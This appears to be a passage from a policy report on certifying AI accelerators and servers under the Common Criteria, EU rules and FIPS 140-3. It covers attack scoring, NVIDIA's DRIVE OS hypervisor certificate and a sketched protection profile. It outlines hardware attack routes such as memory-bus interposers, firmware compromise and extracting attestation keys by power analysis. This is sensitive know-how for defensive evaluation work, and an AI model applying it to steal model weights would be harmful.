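| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3, 4 and 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | None |

The attack scores 21 points, which rates as High, so only AVA_VAN.5 requires the server to resist it. EAL6 and EAL7 include that grade. An attacker could therefore use this attack to steal the weights from a server with an ordinary EAL4 or EAL5 certificate, even if the laboratory and the certification body had done their jobs properly.

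Small differences in judgment can change the result. If the evaluators thought that the attacker needed seven weeks instead of eleven, the total would drop to 18 and the server would also fail AVA_VAN.4. According to the methodology, the values "are not mathematically proven", and evaluators may choose numbers between those in the table. The methodology also notes that one weakness can make another easier to exploit, so a product with several flaws that are difficult to exploit may deserve a lower rating than any single flaw would suggest.

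Scores also fall when attackers share what they know. If somebody published instructions for the interposer, a proficient technician might repeat the attack in two weeks. The time would then score 2 and the expertise 3, bringing the total to 10. The server would fail AVA_VAN.3 as well, even though it had not changed.

A vendor can avoid the problem by assuming in the security target that only trustworthy staff can enter the data centre. The attack is then impossible in the evaluated environment, and the server can pass even at AVA_VAN.5. The methodology gives the example of a site where regular patrols would catch an intruder who needs two weeks of access. Patrols are a much weaker defence against an employee who needs only a few hours and has a reason to be there.

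Buyers may not learn about the attack from the evaluation either. Under the Swedish guidance, evaluators are not expected to test for attacks harder than the claimed grade requires them to consider. CSEC requires them to report weaknesses that only a stronger attacker could exploit, but only for the next category up. In an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation that category is Enhanced-Basic, so the laboratory could leave out a 21-point attack even if it knew of one.

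Some types of hardware have their own scoring rules. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a presentation from an industry body for secure devices, compares the general table with the one for smart cards. The smart-card table scores the discovery of an attack separately from its use on another card. The distinction also makes sense for accelerators, since a thief who buys a finished interposer doesn't have to repeat the months of research behind it. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives another method for equipment in protective enclosures. A laboratory evaluating an AI server would need to ask its certification body which rules to apply.

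The general table may also change. ISO (2026) published a new edition of the methodology in May 2026. Earlier changes have taken years to phase in. Laboratories could start evaluations under the pre-2022 version until June 2024, and certification bodies will accept security targets based on the older profiles until the end of 2027.

### Recognition in other countries

Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, member countries accept one another's certificates. NIAP counted 31 members in 2023 and wrote that vendors can often evaluate a product once and then sell it worldwide.

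The arrangement covers only some certificates, however. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a summary by the German certification body BSI, members have since 2014 recognised certificates based strictly on a collaborative protection profile, which several countries have developed together. They recognise other product certificates only for assurance components up to EAL2, a low level, plus the component that covers how the vendor fixes flaws.

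If the server earned a German EAL6 certificate, other members would therefore have to recognise only the EAL2 part of it. That part includes AVA_VAN.2, which the server could meet even if the attack on the memory bus succeeded. Foreign buyers can read the German report and choose to trust it, but the arrangement does not require their governments to.

Recognition doesn't guarantee a place on national purchasing lists either. CSEC's *Scheme Note 21* explains how a vendor whose product is certified in Sweden can seek a US listing. CSEC assesses whether the security target complies exactly with a profile that NIAP has approved.

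### The EU scheme and the Cyber Resilience Act

Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482 created the EUCC, the EU's own certification scheme based on the Common Criteria. Certification bodies began issuing certificates under it in 2025, and every member state must recognise them. The scheme does not allow vendors to certify themselves. Its two levels are "substantial", which corresponds to AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2, and "high", which corresponds to AVA_VAN.3, 4 or 5. A "high" certificate therefore might not require resistance to the attack on the memory bus, so a buyer would have to check for AVA_VAN.5.

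The regulation originally referred to older versions of the standard and, as Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2024) pointed out, set no deadline for vendors to stop using them. An amendment reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law, provides transitional rules for the 2022 edition. Some of these rules cover evaluations of security chips and Java Card systems that began before 1 October 2026.

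EUCC certificates are voluntary, but the Cyber Resilience Act gives vendors another reason to get them. This EU law sets security requirements for most products with digital components and is due to apply in full from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers can assess most products themselves, but the Act has stricter procedures for "important" products, which it divides into classes I and II, and for "critical" products.

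The Act's lists of products subject to stricter rules do not name AI accelerators or servers. Class I includes operating systems, network interfaces, and microprocessors and application-specific chips with security-related functions. An accelerator with secure boot and memory encryption could belong in Class I if regulators treat it as one of these chips. But the Act classifies products by their core functionality, so a vendor might argue that its accelerator falls outside the class because its core function is arithmetic.

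Other parts of an AI data centre fit the lists more clearly. Class II includes hypervisors and tamper-resistant microprocessors. Critical products include hardware devices with security boxes, which can include the sealed modules where companies store encryption keys. A server does not enter a stricter class just because one of its components belongs to that class.

Makers of class I products can still assess their own products if they fully apply the relevant EU standards. Class II products need an outside assessment or, where a suitable scheme is available, an EU certificate at "substantial" or above. The Commission can also make certificates compulsory for critical products. Because "substantial" goes no higher than AVA_VAN.2, a maker could use a certificate to meet its obligations under the Act and still sell a product that a technician with an interposer could attack.

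## What one NVIDIA certificate covers and excludes

In February 2026 NVIDIA obtained a Common Criteria certificate for DRIVE OS Virtualization Software 6.0.9.3.1, a hypervisor for vehicles. It runs several virtual machines on one chip, so a car maker can, for example, keep the driving software separate from the entertainment system. The certificate is not evidence about the H100 or any other chip in an AI server, but the public security target and certification report show what NVIDIA includes in a security claim, and what it excludes, when an outside laboratory is going to check it.

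SGS Brightsight, a laboratory in Delft, did the evaluation. TrustCB, a company that runs the Dutch scheme in cooperation with the interior ministry, issued the certificate. NVIDIA (2025) dates the first version of its security target to August 2024 and lists 13 revisions, several in response to comments. The certificate came 18 months after the first version.

### The claim

NVIDIA claims that the hypervisor provides four protections. It keeps each virtual machine's private memory and hardware separate from the others'. It gives each machine an identity that the machine cannot forge. It limits each machine to the services and hardware that the configuration assigns to it, and it stops outsiders from reading or changing messages between two machines.

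The assurance level is EAL4 augmented with ALC_FLR.1, which requires the vendor to have a basic procedure for fixing reported flaws. The security target follows no protection profile, so NVIDIA chose the threats and requirements itself. The assumed attacker has "Enhanced-Basic" potential, so an attack whose difficulty scores 14 points or more does not count against the product. NVIDIA describes two such attackers, both outsiders. One exploits a flaw in the hypervisor or in a virtual machine, and the other inserts malicious code into an application that secure boot does not check.

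NVIDIA does not promise that the hypervisor will keep running. It also does not fully guarantee separation in time, so one virtual machine might slow another down.

### Four files inside the boundary

The evaluated product consists of four binary files:

- `kernel.bin`, the core of the hypervisor
- `sidekick`, a helper that runs once for each virtual machine and handles some of its errors and requests
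- `sysmgr`, which coordinates changes of state, such as starting a virtual machine
- `pct.bin`, a table that lists the virtual machines and what each may use

The hypervisor enforces the table but does not check whether it is correct. NVIDIA explains that the policy decisions are made when the software is integrated into a vehicle. If a car maker mistakenly gives the entertainment system a channel to the camera data, the hypervisor will let the images through.

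### What lies outside but has to be trusted

The security target lists three further components that the hypervisor needs. All three come from NVIDIA, and none is part of the evaluated product.

| Component | What it does | What NVIDIA assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Orin chip | Runs the software, and contains the memory hardware that enforces the separation | It works correctly, is physically secure, and has no side effects that endanger security |
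| Tegra Core Firmware | Checks the hypervisor at start-up, supplies its settings, and provides a monitor at the processor's highest privilege level | It works correctly, and nobody can use it to attack the hypervisor |
| Secure-world software | Runs in a separate protected mode of the processor | It works correctly, and nobody can use it to attack the hypervisor |

Sensitive keys are used in the secure world. NVIDIA's developer guide for DRIVE OS 6.0 describes trusted applications that perform cryptographic operations for virtual machines without exposing the keys to those machines.

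The hypervisor cannot check the firmware, because the firmware runs first. NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Boot Flow* explains that two small processors start before the main one and prepare the hardware for it. In NVIDIA's *Jetson AGX Orin Boot Flow*, which covers a related product with an Orin chip, the first program to load sets the chip's internal firewalls, reserves areas of memory and loads the next program. A hypervisor that starts later inherits all of those settings.

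NVIDIA assumes that the hardware is "physically secure and resistant to tampering". A data centre with guards might meet that condition, but a car is harder to secure because it is parked on the street overnight, mechanics have access to it during servicing, and its owner may want to modify it.

NVIDIA also assumes that the code "does not intentionally or by mistake introduce malicious functionalities (such as backdoors)". The assumption covers the hypervisor's own code, which is odd because Part 1 of the Common Criteria allows assumptions only about the environment, not the product's behavior, since evaluators do not test assumptions. NVIDIA may have meant its staff, since the matching objective requires only that developers and users be trustworthy and competent. Brightsight accepted the wording but still looked for hidden functions. Read literally, though, the assumption takes for granted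 that the code has no backdoors, which is what China's regulator questioned about the H20.

### One threat, from top to bottom

One of the four threats NVIDIA lists, T.Data_Leakage, is that an attacker recovers some or all of the contents of memory. For example, an attacker whose malicious app has taken over a car's entertainment system, which runs in one virtual machine, might try to get camera images from the driving system, which runs in another.

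The main objective countering this threat, O.Spatial_Isolation, requires the hypervisor to protect each virtual machine's private resources from disclosure and unauthorised change. The hypervisor's other three objectives support it. For instance, separating the memory of the entertainment and driving systems would achieve nothing if the entertainment system could pass itself off as the driving system.

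Two functional requirements, FDP_ACC.2/Memory and FDP_ACF.1/Memory, turn the objective into rules. The first says that the rules apply to every access. The second says when a virtual machine may read a page, which is a fixed-size block of physical memory. The hypervisor must have linked the page to that machine's identity, and the page must also be one of three types:

- private to that machine
- shared, with that machine at one of the two ends of the channel
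- a page of settings

The rules prohibit everything else. The camera images are in the driving system's private pages, so the entertainment system may not read them.

Three hardware units on the Orin chip enforce the rules. One checks memory access by the main processor, another checks access by devices that read memory directly, and the third checks access by a GPU. The hypervisor fills in the tables that these units use, and the page types then stay fixed while the system runs. When the malicious app tries to reach a camera page, the tables give it no permission, so the hardware interrupts the processor. The hypervisor then stops the entertainment system on that processor core and reports an error to the Tegra Core Firmware.

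The third unit is the closest the evaluation comes to an AI accelerator. It covers how the hypervisor limits the memory a GPU can access, but not the GPU itself.

In its account of the implementation, NVIDIA says the hardware units guarantee separation "under the assumption A.OE_Security". This assumption is that nobody can use the firmware or the secure-world software to attack the hypervisor.

### How bad firmware would defeat the objective

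An attacker who controlled the Tegra Core Firmware could get the camera images in at least two ways. At start-up, the attacker could make the firmware accept an altered `pct.bin` that connects the entertainment system to a channel carrying the images. The hypervisor would then enforce the altered table and deliver the images. While the car was running, the attacker could use the firmware's monitor. On Arm processors such as Orin's, the monitor has more privilege than a hypervisor, so it could read the images directly without the hypervisor detecting an error.

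The secure-world software is exposed differently, because the hypervisor deliberately gives virtual machines channels to it so they can use its services. An attacker who had compromised the entertainment system could send a malformed request through one of those channels. If the secure-world code that reads these requests had a bug, the attacker might take over the secure-world software without physical access to the car.

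None of this would contradict the certificate. Brightsight and TrustCB confirmed only that, if the assumptions hold, an attacker of the stated strength cannot read another machine's memory. Once someone controls the firmware, the assumptions no longer hold and the claim doesn't apply. The hypervisor would still meet its claim even if a layman could break the firmware in an afternoon. NVIDIA acknowledges that if the firmware assumption fails, all four of the hypervisor's objectives suffer, and that the effects "may hit every aspect of TOE operation" (TOE, or target of evaluation, is the evaluated product).

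Flaws of this kind have been found in NVIDIA's boot code. Katze's *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* describes one in the Tegra X2, an older chip that Tesla used in two versions of its Autopilot computer. The flaw affects every Tegra X2 and is in code that NVIDIA cannot patch. heise online's *AI platforms* reports another in the boot firmware of NVIDIA's Jetson and IGX Orin products, which let someone with physical access run malicious code until NVIDIA released an update. Neither report shows that DRIVE OS on Orin has the same problem, but both give reason not to assume that its boot firmware is correct.

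NVIDIA and the car maker both sign the earliest boot programs, so a forger would need both keys. But as on the H100, signatures don't protect against mistakes in the signed code.

### What the laboratory did

*Certification Report NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* (Brown, 2026) summarises the evaluation for TrustCB in 11 pages. Brightsight repeated NVIDIA's entire test plan, although EAL4 requires only a sample, and added a few tests of its own. All of them gave the expected results. The bibliography lists audits of three NVIDIA sites, two in Santa Clara and one in Reno.

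The evaluators then spent three weeks trying to break the hypervisor, with one week each on malformed input, hidden functions, and data that the software might accept without checking where it came from. These are sensible choices. An attacker inside a virtual machine would obviously try malformed input, and the search for hidden functions partly tests the assumption about backdoors. The evaluators found no exploitable vulnerabilities.

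The evaluators spent all three weeks on logical tests, so they did not attack the hardware with probes or disturb its power supply. Brown also writes that they checked the product's countermeasures "under emulator conditions", and he names no physical chip in the test configuration. An emulator is software that imitates a chip. It can show whether the hypervisor fills in its memory tables correctly, but it is unlikely to reproduce a manufacturing fault or a design error in Orin's memory hardware. The laboratory could test this way because the security target assumes that the hardware is sound.

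One passage in the certification report is misleading. Brown writes that the evaluation revealed no threats that the product's own security functions fail to counter. Right after this is a template instruction, left in by mistake, to "Retain this sentence only if there are no environmental assumptions" or policies that counter threats. Under that rule, Brown's sentence should have been deleted, because NVIDIA's own rationale for data leakage relies on assumptions of secure initialisation, correct hardware and correct firmware, all of them outside the product. The mistake doesn't cast doubt on the tests, but a buyer who read only that page would think that the hypervisor counters every threat unaided.

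### Conditions on use

According to Brown, the result depends on the customer following NVIDIA's guidance and making sure that every assumption in the security target is true of the real vehicle. Brown lists all nine guidance documents as supplied to the customer, but the security target says that NVIDIA provides three of them through a server inside its own network. One of these three defines the correct use of the hypervisor's interfaces, so a car maker should confirm that it can get a copy.

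The customer should also decide how soon the product needs a new assessment, because methods of attack improve, and then request one from NVIDIA, the certificate's sponsor. sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1*, an entry in a public database of certificates, lists an expiry date of 19 February 2031 and no maintenance updates. Five years is a long time for one software version. NVIDIA has already published a developer guide for DriveOS 7.2.5, and a car maker that moves to that newer line will not be covered, because the certificate applies only to 6.0.9.3.1.

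### When an exclusion is sound

A narrow boundary lets evaluators examine four files more thoroughly than they could examine an entire operating system. The hypervisor is also a reasonable place to start, since it is directly exposed to any attacker who has taken over a virtual machine.

Leaving a component out is sound if someone else has evaluated it. The Common Criteria give the example of an operating system that needs a firewall, which a separate evaluation may cover. The second evaluation must cover the version in use, the property the first relies on, and an attacker at least as strong as the one the first assumes. PSA Certified's *i.MX93 EdgeLock Secure Enclave Certificates* (2024) documents one such evaluation. The laboratory Riscure evaluated the security enclave inside a processor that NXP sells for vehicles and other devices, and the certificate names the exact hardware and firmware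 versions. The vendor of a hypervisor for that processor could cite the certificate as evidence about the enclave, but not about the rest of the chip.

DRIVE OS seems to have no equivalent. Brown states that the evaluation reused no earlier results, and sec-certs' automated search found no linked certificates. NVIDIA has announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD certified its automotive engineering processes under ISO 21434, a vehicle cybersecurity standard. A good process makes mistakes less likely, but certifying it does not test the resulting firmware. NVIDIA has also submitted the security controller of a newer chip, Vera, for validation of its cryptography. That review began in September 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, and would not cover Orin.

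An exclusion can also be sound if the buyer is able to make the assumption behind it true. A data centre owner can control who enters the server room. A car maker has much less control over a vehicle after the sale, and neither can do much about a dishonest engineer at NVIDIA.

The firmware is the hardest exclusion to defend. Under the Common Criteria, a third-party component becomes part of the environment if the evaluators cannot get the evidence for it, and the security target must then state that the component works as intended. That reasoning doesn't fit the Tegra Core Firmware, because NVIDIA wrote it, gives it the same version number as the hypervisor, and presumably has the source code and test results that Brightsight would need. Including it would have made the evaluation longer and more expensive. Because it was excluded, the three weeks of independent attacks give a car maker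 evidence only about the hypervisor, and the car maker has to take NVIDIA's word about the code that starts it.

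## What a protection profile for an AI accelerator would contain

NVIDIA wrote the security target for its vehicle hypervisor without a protection profile, so it could choose the threats itself and leave the firmware outside the evaluation boundary. There seems to be no protection profile for AI accelerators in late 2026, so a vendor that wanted to certify one would have the same freedom.

Common Criteria's *Protection Profiles*, the main international register, had 285 entries on 26 July 2026, including old versions. They cover passports, cash registers, alcohol interlocks for cars and a system that identifies waste bins, but not GPUs or other AI accelerators. On the same date, *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)*, Common Criteria's register of profiles that several countries developed together, had no accelerator profile either. The Common Criteria Users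 Forum (CCUF) lists the groups that write profiles, and in August 2026 it listed none for accelerators. Web searches in early December 2026 found no draft. A profile might exist that these searches missed, because the main register is incomplete and omits, for example, a current US profile for computers.

### The two nearest profiles

In the US, NIAP published version 2.0 of its *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* on 16 April 2026. The profile covers the hardware and firmware of servers, desktop computers, laptops and tablets. It lists graphics processors among the usual components and includes any baseboard management controller that can update a server's firmware. Vendors should identify a separate root of trust for firmware that runs from an add-in card, which could be a GPU.

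The profile has two use cases for servers. One assumes that the data centre keeps intruders out, and adds only audit logs and a login for administrators. The other adds physical protections for owners who can't rely on the data centre's physical security or want more than it provides.

Neither use case covers a cloud provider that reads its customers' model weights. NIAP uses "tenant" to mean the software that runs on the machine, usually an operating system or hypervisor. A cloud provider's hypervisor is therefore the tenant that the platform serves, even if the provider uses it to spy on customers' virtual machines. NIAP also assumes that administrators are trustworthy and excludes direct attacks by one tenant on another.

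A vendor may claim that its platform offers a trusted execution environment, an isolated area similar to those used in confidential computing. NIAP ties this optional requirement to a standard from a forum of mobile network operators. The profile specifies no test for it, so evaluators only have to read the vendor's description and manual. A vendor can't add a stricter requirement, because the profile demands exact conformance and allows no add-on modules.

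DSC-iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (version 2.1, 17 November 2025) covers a much smaller product. A dedicated security component is a chip, or an isolated part of one, that stores keys and performs security tasks for the rest of a device. The root of trust inside an accelerator could be one. The profile requires the component to resist physical attacks and to stay secure when an attacker deliberately causes faults. It does not cover the memory that holds a model's weights or the processors that use them.

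Google and Samsung contributed to this profile, along with two testing companies and the US and UK certification schemes. NVIDIA is not among the named contributors. Corsec (2026), a certification consultancy, reports that NIAP has endorsed version 2.1, but the international register lists no certification report for it, so it is outside mutual recognition for now.

| Function of an accelerator | Computing platforms, version 2.0 | Security components, version 2.1 |
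|---|---|---|
| Checking firmware at start-up | Covered | Covered for the component's own firmware |
| Refusing old firmware | Covered for updates that the device checks before installing | Depends on the vendor's selections |
| Proving the device's identity and state | Optional check of hardware identities, with no test | Optional |
| Keeping host software out of accelerator memory | Only the optional trusted execution environment, with no test | Missing |
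| Wiping memory between customers | Encryption keys only | The component's own data only |
| Encrypting traffic between accelerators | Missing | Missing |
| Resisting physical attack | Server use case with enhanced security | Covered |
| Securing the management controller | Covered | Missing |

Both profiles require only AVA_VAN.1, the lowest grade of vulnerability analysis. Some European profiles for small components require more. A German-certified profile for a secure subsystem inside a larger chip requires AVA_VAN.5, and a French-certified profile for baseboard management controllers requires EAL2, which includes only AVA_VAN.2.

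### An outline for an accelerator

The following outline is illustrative, and no standards body has proposed it. A real profile would also need detailed instructions for laboratories. For security components, Common Criteria's *Evaluation Activities for collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2024) is a separate mandatory document that provides them.

The boundary contains the accelerator chip, the memory in the same package, all firmware that runs on the chip, and the root of trust, so a vendor could not declare its own firmware part of the environment, as NVIDIA did with DRIVE OS. The host processor, the driver, the management controller and the switches between accelerators are outside it. The outline assumes that the host processor protects the customer's virtual machine, that nobody has stolen the vendor's signing key, and that the factory can be trusted,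 but not that the cloud provider's administrators can be.

The attacker may control all software on the host, rent the accelerator before or after the victim, or attach equipment to the connections outside the package. For attacks on the device's identity, the attacker may also buy an accelerator and take it apart.

| Threat | Objective | Common Criteria requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Host software reads accelerator memory | Only the customer's protected virtual machine can read the customer's data | FDP_ACC.2 and FDP_ACF.1: access rules that cover every operation |
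| Data remains between tenants | The next tenant can recover nothing from the last one | FDP_RIP.2: removal of leftover data from all resources |
| Someone replaces the firmware or reinstalls an old version | The accelerator runs only firmware that the vendor has signed and not withdrawn | FPT_PPF_EXT.1, FPT_ROT_EXT.2 and FPT_RPL.1/Rollback: protected firmware, checks at start-up and refusal of old versions |
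| Someone forges a device's identity | Only the genuine chip can sign a report in its own name | FPT_ROT_EXT.3, FDP_DAU.1/Prove and FPT_PHP.3: signed reports and resistance to physical attack |
| Someone reads traffic between accelerators | A tap on the link reveals none of the data | FDP_UCT.1 and FTP_ITC.1: confidential transfer over a protected channel |

Codes with "EXT" are extensions that profile writers define themselves, so the same code can mean different things in different profiles. FPT_ROT_EXT.3 concerns signed reports both here and in the security component profile, but NIAP uses it for checks on hardware parts.

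**Reading memory from the host.** The laboratory can hide a secret value among the weights and search for it from the host, as in the earlier H100 example. The security component profile uses FDP_ACC.1, which applies access rules only to a listed subset of operations, so a vendor could leave undocumented registers, like the H100's, off the list. FDP_ACC.2 would require the vendor to account for all of them.

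Evaluators should also try debug ports, which engineers use to examine a chip during production. NIAP's profile, a good model for this test, requires vendors to disclose the ports to evaluators, though not to customers. Evaluators compare the vendor's list with public documents and reverse engineers' findings, then connect probes and run every documented command that reads data. An accelerator profile should also require them to run any undocumented commands they find in the source code.

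Evaluators could adapt NIAP's test for erased encryption keys to check whether model weights remain in memory after deletion. In the NIAP test, evaluators record a key, use it, copy the device's memory to a file and search the file for the key to confirm that their search works. After the device destroys the key, they copy the memory again and search for the whole key and for fragments of it. If they find a fragment of 32 or more consecutive bits, the device fails immediately.

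The 32-bit limit would not work for an H100, which has 80 billion bytes of memory. If the memory contained random-looking data after a wipe, any given 32-bit pattern would appear by chance in about 19 places (80 billion / 2^32), so an accelerator that had wiped its memory correctly would fail. With 64-bit fragments, the expected number of chance matches falls to about four billionths.

The laboratory should end the first tenant's session in several ways, including a crash and a sudden reset, because a wipe that runs at a normal shutdown might not run after a crash. A second tenant's program can't read all of the chip's memory, so the vendor would need to supply a test version that can. NIAP already expects vendors to provide such tools for its key test.

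**Replaced or old firmware.** NIAP requires evaluators to make at least three attempts to overwrite firmware without using the official update process. They target the first firmware that runs after start-up, the update mechanism, and firmware that the device has already checked since it started. The last target matters because an attacker could change the code after the check. A laboratory would repeat these attempts on each of the H100's security processors.

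Evaluators then alter some firmware and restart the machine, which must respond to the failed check at the first restart. If they decide the alteration would take too much time or money, NIAP lets them accept the vendor's test results instead, provided the certification scheme agrees. An accelerator profile should not allow this, because the vendor can prepare a faulty firmware file for the evaluators to use.

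To test for rollback, evaluators install an old version that the vendor signed and later withdrew because of a flaw. The accelerator must refuse it even though the signature is genuine. This protection may also prevent operators from going back to an earlier version if a new one is unreliable.

**Forged identity.** *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025), a student research project, explains why attestation is harder to protect than secure boot. Secure boot only requires the chip to stop anyone from overwriting a public key, whereas attestation requires it to keep a private key secret. Anyone who extracts that private key can forge the chip's reports.

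Guards at the data centre can't stop a thief from buying an accelerator, extracting its key in a private workshop, and writing software that imitates the accelerator. If someone inside a data centre then runs that software, a customer's attestation check could accept it and release the model weights.

The laboratory should therefore try to extract the key from sample chips by measuring their power use while they sign reports and disturbing their power supply. Suppose one expert with specialised equipment and public documents succeeds in three months. On the Common Criteria scale, the attack scores 10 points for time, 6 for expertise, 4 for equipment and none for access, because the attacker owns the chip. The total is 20, which counts as High, so the chip would fail only at AVA_VAN.5.

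Evaluators can also run cheaper tests. They can send the checking software a report signed with an invented key, a genuine report with one value changed, and a copy of an old report, and confirm that it rejects all three.

**Traffic between accelerators.** Evaluators make two accelerators exchange a known value, record the signals on the link and search the recording for that value. An H100 in the eight-GPU mode would fail this test because its links are unencrypted. Even if the value doesn't appear, the encryption could be weak, so the vendor should give the laboratory the keys from a test session. Evaluators can then decrypt the recording and confirm that every message used the claimed encryption method. They should also alter messages on the link and check that the receiving accelerator rejects them.

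The outline could require different grades of vulnerability analysis for different parts of the accelerator, with AVA_VAN.5 for the root of trust and AVA_VAN.3 for the rest. There is a precedent in a "multi-assurance" set of profiles for security chips, which is dated February 2026 in the international register.

### Choosing the boundary

A profile could define a smaller boundary around the security block, which contains the root of trust and its keys, or a larger one around a whole rack.

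| Boundary | Cost and test effort | Usefulness to a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Security block | Lowest. Evaluators have little code to read and may be able to test the same block in a cheaper chip | Evidence about the device's identity and start-up checks, but not about weights in memory |
| Whole accelerator | High. Evaluators need source code, special test versions and expensive samples | Evidence that weights are safe on one accelerator, under stated assumptions about the host |
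| Rack | Highest. Several suppliers have to provide evidence, and few laboratories could afford to damage the samples | Closest to what the buyer runs, but updates soon make the certified version obsolete |

The boundary can be even smaller than the security block. TÜV Rheinland (2022) certified a set of encryption circuits from Rambus, which supplies designs to chipmakers, at EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5. SGS Brightsight, which later tested NVIDIA's hypervisor, evaluated them. The circuits do one job, so evaluators can examine them in depth. A buyer of a finished accelerator would learn from the certificate only that one part of it resists skilled attackers.

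The rule on core functionality that atsec describes might also make it hard for a vendor to get a US listing for the security block alone. A company that sells accelerators would have to argue that its customers buy them for the security block, while one that sells the block as a separate product would easily meet the rule.

At the other extreme, a rack contains products from many companies. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* shows how much evidence even one server needs. Its example, a Dell server with two AMD processors and eight NVIDIA GPUs, has separate entries for the server platform, the processors' protections and the GPUs' confidential mode. Each entry names who is responsible for the evidence, such as the manufacturer or the company that assembles the system.

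Updates are also a problem. If a rack has ten kinds of firmware and each gets four updates a year, some of its firmware changes about every nine days. The owner would have to either delay security fixes or run a version that nobody had certified.

The whole accelerator is probably the best boundary for a first profile. It is the smallest boundary that contains the weights while the chip uses them, and one company controls most of the evidence. Vendors could reduce the cost by having the security block evaluated first.

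### Reusing a certificate in a larger evaluation

DSC-iTC designed its profile so that a vendor can evaluate a security component once and reuse the evidence for every device that contains an identical one. A vendor can do this in two ways.

The simpler way is to leave the component out of the larger evaluation, so that the laboratory testing the server doesn't have to test the component again. NIAP's computing platform profile allows this if the component has passed an evaluation against the DSC-iTC profile or is going through one at the same time.

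The other way is a composite evaluation, in which the second laboratory builds on the first one's results and examines how the parts work together. For an accelerator, it would proceed roughly as follows:

1. The first laboratory evaluates the security block. The vendor documents the block's interface, and its security target sets out the assumptions.
2. The second laboratory confirms that the accelerator contains exactly the certified version of the block.
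3. It checks that the accelerator meets each assumption. If the block's certificate assumes that only trusted firmware can send it commands, for example, the accelerator has to keep all other software away from it.
4. It attacks the connection between the block and the rest of the chip, and tests everything that the first evaluation did not cover.

Leaving the block out is cheaper, but it can miss mistakes in how the accelerator uses the block. The name of the Rambus product, "AES-ECB-DPA-FIA cores", suggests that the circuits encrypt each 16-byte piece of data separately, a method known as ECB. ECB turns identical pieces of data into identical encrypted pieces. If a chip designer used the circuits to encrypt memory without adding anything to vary the result, an attacker could see where the same 16 bytes of weights were repeated, even though the circuits worked as certified.

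A certificate under the DSC-iTC profile, which requires only AVA_VAN.1, would be weak support for an accelerator whose root of trust must meet AVA_VAN.5. The second laboratory would have to repeat much of the analysis. A vendor that plans to reuse a certificate should choose the higher grade at the start, perhaps by using the German-certified profile for secure subsystems.

Certificates also expire. The one for the Rambus circuits ends in July 2027, when an accelerator that went on sale in 2026 could easily still be in use.

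### The debate over a common profile

The main argument for a common profile is that individual vendors would no longer choose which threats their products are evaluated against. If every vendor had to show that host software can't read accelerator memory, buyers could compare the results, and a vendor whose product failed could not quietly replace that claim with an easier one. Governments and large buyers could also refer to the profile in contracts. Ruiloba Portilla surveyed existing standards for a similar purpose, as a basis for minimum requirements that policymakers could use.

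Differences between products make a shared profile harder to write, but not necessarily impossible. The Open Compute Project, an industry group, found that accelerators from different vendors had management interfaces with little in common, and responded with a shared specification.

One objection is that accelerators change too quickly for a protection profile to keep up. NVIDIA now aims to release a new generation or a major upgrade every year. NIAP began work on its computing platform profile in November 2020, published version 1.0 in February 2022 and took another four years to publish version 2.0. In those four years, NVIDIA introduced Hopper and Blackwell and announced Rubin.

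But a profile can outlast the products it covers if it describes results rather than designs. For example, a requirement that a tenant can recover nothing from the previous one would suit Rubin as well as Hopper. *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026), from Eurosmart, the digital security industry's trade association, announces a new version of the profile for security chips. The previous version, from February 2014, lasted twelve years.

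The length of each evaluation is a more serious problem. If evaluating an accelerator took 18 months, as it did for NVIDIA's hypervisor, and began at launch, the accelerator's successor would already be on sale when the certificate was issued. The certificate would still help companies that keep their accelerators for several years, but not the first buyers. Vendors could shorten the wait by starting the evaluation before launch and reusing the same security block across several generations.

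Another objection is that NVIDIA and its rivals don't want to reveal their designs to one another. Evaluators can test a product using confidential documents that competitors never see, but the vendors would write the profile together. If none of them would explain how its firmware works, they might agree only on requirements too vague to test.

The most worrying objection is that vendors would help write the requirements and might choose ones their products already meet. NIAP's computing platform profile gives some reason for concern. It includes the risk that one tenant might learn another's secrets through side channels, but the only countermeasure it lists is a trusted way to install updates. Neither the optional check of hardware identities nor the trusted execution environment has a test. These gaps don't prove that vendors weakened the profile, although NIAP notes that version 2.0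 includes feedback from its technical community.

This could happen with accelerators. If vendors had written a profile in 2023, when the H100 was NVIDIA's leading product, they would probably have left out any requirement to encrypt traffic between accelerators. An H100 could then have passed evaluation, and buyers might have assumed that its links to other accelerators were secure.

NIAP has a partial remedy called an objective requirement, which is a feature that vendors don't yet have to provide but that NIAP wants to encourage, such as the check of hardware identities. A group that wrote an accelerator profile in 2023 could have made encrypted links an objective requirement, then made them compulsory once Blackwell was on sale. For this to work, the group would need members who don't sell accelerators, such as cloud customers, laboratories and government agencies, and who are willing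 to approve a profile that some current products fail.

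## Validation of the cryptography inside accelerators

Accelerators have no dedicated protection profile yet, but NVIDIA's H100 has passed a narrower independent evaluation. In the summer of 2026 it received certificate 5446 under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which are the bounded hardware, firmware or software that performs encryption and holds keys. US federal agencies must use validated modules to encrypt sensitive data, and Canada enforces the standard too. Certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, moved to historical status on 21 September 2026, according to Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*, so vendors now need FIPS 140-3 certificates for new federal business.

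### From the boundary to the certificate

The vendor first draws a boundary around the module, which need not match the product on sale. Thales TCT's *FIPS 140 certifications* gives the example of a server in which the validated module is only a card inside. Micron has submitted a smaller module, a security block within a storage controller chip. The vendor can also exclude parts inside the boundary if it shows that they can't affect the module's security.

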